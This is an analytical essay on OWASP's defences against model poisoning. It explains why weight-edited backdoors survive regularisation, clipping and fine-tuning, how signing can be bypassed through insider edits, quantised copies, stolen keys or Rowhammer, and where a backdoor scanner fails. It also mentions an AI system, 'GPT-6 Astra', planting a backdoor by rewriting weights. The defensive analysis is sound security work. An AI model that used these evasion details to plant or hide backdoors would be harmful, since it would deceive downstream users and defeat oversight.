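Cryptographic techniques are the only one of OWASP's three mitigations for model poisoning that would do much against an attacker who edits a finished model. Regularisation acts during training, before the edit happens. Robust model design is hard to assess because OWASP doesn't explain what the design should withstand.

### Regularisation

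OWASP recommends adding L1 or L2 regularisation to the loss function, to prevent overfitting and so make model poisoning less likely. A model overfits when it learns the quirks of its training examples instead of the general pattern. With an L2 penalty, the training program minimises

L(θ) + λ‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L(θ) is the ordinary loss, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (L1 uses absolute values instead of squares.) Each training step becomes

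w′ = w − η(∂L/∂w + 2λw)

so every weight drifts towards zero unless the training examples push it the other way.

The penalty has an effect only during training. The six numbers in the digit reader's backdoor (four 1s, −3.5 and 20) add 416.25 to ‖θ‖², but the bank's software loads the file and uses its weights without calculating that sum.

Suppose the bank later trains the altered model further on clean images, with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001. The attacker's unit outputs zero on those images, so only the penalty changes its weights, and each step shrinks the six numbers by 0.0002%. After 100,000 steps, the trigger adds 6.7 to the score for "2" instead of 10. If the other scores stay the same, an image that scores 8 for "5" and 3 for "2" without the trigger is still classified as "2" with it, by 9.7 to 8. The backdoor would stop working on that image after about 173,000 steps.

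A more direct way to limit a finished model's weights is to clip them, which means forcing every weight into a fixed range. Hong and colleagues tried clipping against their handcrafted backdoors, and also tried adding random noise to the weights, but the backdoors stayed over 98% effective.

OWASP's advice makes more sense for the altered training images in the cheque scenario. If an attacker mislabels a few unrelated 5s as 2s, the model has to learn each one as an exception. That usually takes larger weights, which the penalty discourages. But a backdoor is easier to learn because every poisoned image has the same trigger and the same label.

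The digit reader gives a rough idea of the trade-off. With λ = 0.0001, the six numbers add about 0.04 to the penalty. If 5% of the training images contain the trigger and the model gets them wrong by five points, as in the example above, they add about 0.25 to the usual loss for classifiers. Training would therefore favour the backdoor. A stronger penalty could reverse that, but it would also make it harder for the model to learn its real task. Even then, regularisation would be a defence against data poisoning, and OWASP doesn't list it under ML02.

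### Robust model design

OWASP's second suggestion is to use robust architectures and activation functions. An activation function is the rule that turns a unit's total into its output, such as "pass on positive totals, otherwise output zero".

"Robust" often describes models that still give the right answer when someone tampers with the input, which is the subject of ML01. That kind of robustness doesn't help when the attacker changes the model itself. Hong and colleagues point out that an attacker who alters an image may be limited to changing 1,024 pixels by 3% each, whereas one who edits a network can change millions or billions of weights by any amount.

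OWASP may instead mean designs that tolerate memory faults, such as the bit flips caused by Rowhammer. One flip can make an ordinary 16-bit weight enormous, but if the model stores each weight as a single bit, representing −0.5 or 0.5, a flip can change it by only 1. An activation function capped at 6 likewise limits how large a number any unit can pass on. An attacker would generally need more flips to do the same damage to a model with such a design.

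This protection depends on the attacker making only a few flips, but someone who can write to the weights file can change as many weights as they like. The ceiling of 6 also wouldn't affect the digit reader's backdoor, because the attacker's unit never outputs more than 0.5.

A third possibility, which Hong and colleagues consider, is a network in which a reviewer could understand the purpose of every connection. They object that a connection with a useful purpose may also have a malicious one, and that if people could understand a model line by line, they could write an ordinary program instead. The first objection is a serious problem for any reviewer. The second goes too far, since people can often understand a rule that they would never have found themselves.

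### Cryptographic techniques

OWASP recommends cryptography to prevent unauthorised access or changes to the weights. Encryption, hashing and signing help in different ways.

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. It mainly protects against theft. An insider whose job requires the key can decrypt the weights, edit them and encrypt them again.

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same value. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. If an attacker changes one of the digit reader's 16-bit weights from 0 to 20, only one byte of the file changes, from 00 to 4D in hexadecimal, but the file's hash becomes completely different. Unlike an accuracy test, a hash check therefore detects one altered weight as reliably as a million. But anyone can calculate a hash, so an attacker who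 replaces a model on a download page can also replace the hash published beside it.

A digital signature solves that problem. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key can edit the model but can't produce a valid signature for the edited version.

A model usually consists of several files, including weights, settings and the vocabulary. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that lists every file with its hash and puts one signature over the whole list. To check a model, the user's software recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed list.

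The user also has to specify whose signature to expect. PoisonGPT was uploaded under the misspelled name "EleuterAI" and could have carried a valid signature under that name. The check would have failed only for a user who asked for EleutherAI's signature.

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits, which are signed records of changes, in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. In April 2025, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a free signing library, developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, signed models automatically as people uploaded them. These projects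 make signing easier, but a signature protects only users who check it.

### Edits that a signature won't reveal

A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, warns that a malicious or compromised insider could alter a model between training and publication, and recommends signing at both points. NVIDIA says it signs its models just before publication, so that signature alone wouldn't reveal an earlier edit. Google says its approach assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

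Hong and colleagues go further and suggest that the trainer supply a cryptographic proof that the weights came from the agreed training process. Weights edited afterwards would not match the proof. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites several methods of this kind, which can also keep details of the training private. Hong and colleagues thought efficient proofs were out of reach when they wrote, partly because training on real hardware involves a lot of randomness.

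Anyone who has the signing key can sign an edited model. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the SolarWinds incident as an example of what can happen when a key leaks. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces the risk by replacing permanent keys with short-lived certificates tied to the signer's account. It also records signatures in a public log, so a company that checks the log can spot a signature it didn't authorise. A stolen account remains a problem. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, notes that when someone publishes ordinary software with a stolen upload token, the registry's signature is the same as for a genuine release.

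Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. To fit a language model on a personal computer, they download a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and is often made by a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest third party can put a backdoor in the copy and sign it with their own key.

A user could repeat the conversion and compare hashes, but only with the same settings. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for such copies. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for details of the software build. The obstacle is mostly poor record-keeping. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four repositories from one publisher, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

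Checking for an approximate match is much weaker. Untampered conversions on different machines differ slightly, and Liu and Tsai found that these differences could hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra's backdoor in Qwen2.5-0.5B changed 0.02%. Liu and Tsai's statistical check also missed a targeted edit they tested.

The last gap is that an attacker can change the weights after the model has been verified. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying a model just before loading it into memory, which leaves little time to swap the file. But a Rowhammer attack changes the loaded weights and leaves the signed file intact. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif says that no production system signs each output to tie it to a specific model version. Even such a signature would not necessarily show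 that the loaded weights were unchanged.

### Access control, logging and a trusted copy

OWASP lists insufficient access controls and inadequate monitoring and logging among the weaknesses behind model poisoning, but it does not list access control or monitoring and logging as separate mitigations. Access control is the most direct defence, because the attacker must be able to write to the weights.

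*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found that any member of a Hugging Face organisation with write permission could change any of its models, so an attacker who stole one such account could change them all. A bank could instead let only its release system write to the live weights and require a second person to approve each release.

Restricting people's accounts isn't enough if software can also reach the weights. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that malicious development tools could gain access to them, and that model conversion services add risk. Unlike ML10, the Exchange has a specific control for protecting parameters during development.

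From 1 January 2027, an Illinois law will require large AI developers to guard their models' weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, as the lawyer Lisa Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

Logs help mainly after something has gone wrong. A record of every write to the weights file shows which account changed it and when. OWASP's *Input threats*, another part of the AI Exchange, recommends logging the model version along with its output. If the bank discovered some misread cheques, it could find the version responsible and recheck the other cheques that version had read. Monitoring outputs is unlikely to reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

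The bank should also compare the live weights with the approved ones regularly, not just before deployment. It should keep the approved copy or its hash where the people who can change the live model can't access it. These measures cost very little and would have caught the edit in OWASP's cheque scenario before the bank lost much money.

### Inspecting a model without a trusted copy

A user who downloads a model from an unfamiliar publisher has nothing to compare it with, so they can only try to remove any backdoor or look for signs of one.

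Hong and colleagues tested several such defences on image classifiers. Fine-tuning the models for five epochs (passes through the data) cut the attack success rate by at most about 11%, compared with at most 16% for backdoors planted by data poisoning. They also tried fine-pruning, which removes the filters that respond least to clean images. Even when they allowed accuracy to fall by 5%, the attack succeeded at least 81% of the time. Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for a small pattern capable of changing almost any image's label, had a detection rate of 10% or less in some configurations.

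The researchers knew these defences and designed their backdoors to withstand them. Their results show that a well-informed attacker can defeat the defences, but a less careful attacker might be less successful.

Language models have too many possible triggers to test them all. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to output examples that were used to poison it. Models often memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples especially readily.

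The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. It then tests recurring pieces of text from these outputs as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and unlike the model's normal answer. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others, so that tokens in the rest of the prompt give little weight to the trigger. Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour sharply, for example by producing much the same answer to 24 unrelated questions.

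Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 models with backdoors and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights.

| Models | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that produces a fixed phrase | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that inserts security flaws into code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The detection rates are good for a scanner that doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's aim in advance. But all 41 models in the first row had the same trigger and the same hateful phrase as output, so they are far from 41 independent tests. There were also only 13 clean models, so a scanner that wrongly flagged one in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of them.

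For ML10, the bigger limitation is that the study tested only backdoors created by fine-tuning on poisoned data, not by editing weights directly. When Astra plants a backdoor by rewriting weights, the model never trains on an example containing the trigger, so there is no such example for the scanner to extract, and its first step would probably fail. Its later steps might still recognise the trigger if another method suggested it, but that is also untested.

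Hong and colleagues doubt that any defence can stop every backdoor, although they believe that for any single backdoored network, some detector would find the backdoor. They compare the problem to finding malicious code hidden in a compiled program. Neural networks can represent almost any function, and checking what a network does is NP-hard, which means no known method is efficient in every case. This argument concerns the hardest cases and doesn't rule out a detector that works on most real attacks.

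The scanner's results are compatible with that view, because it looks for one family of backdoors and offers no guarantee. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to it, and Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences. A clean scan gives a user some reason to think that nobody fine-tuned a simple backdoor into the model, but very little evidence that nobody edited its weights.
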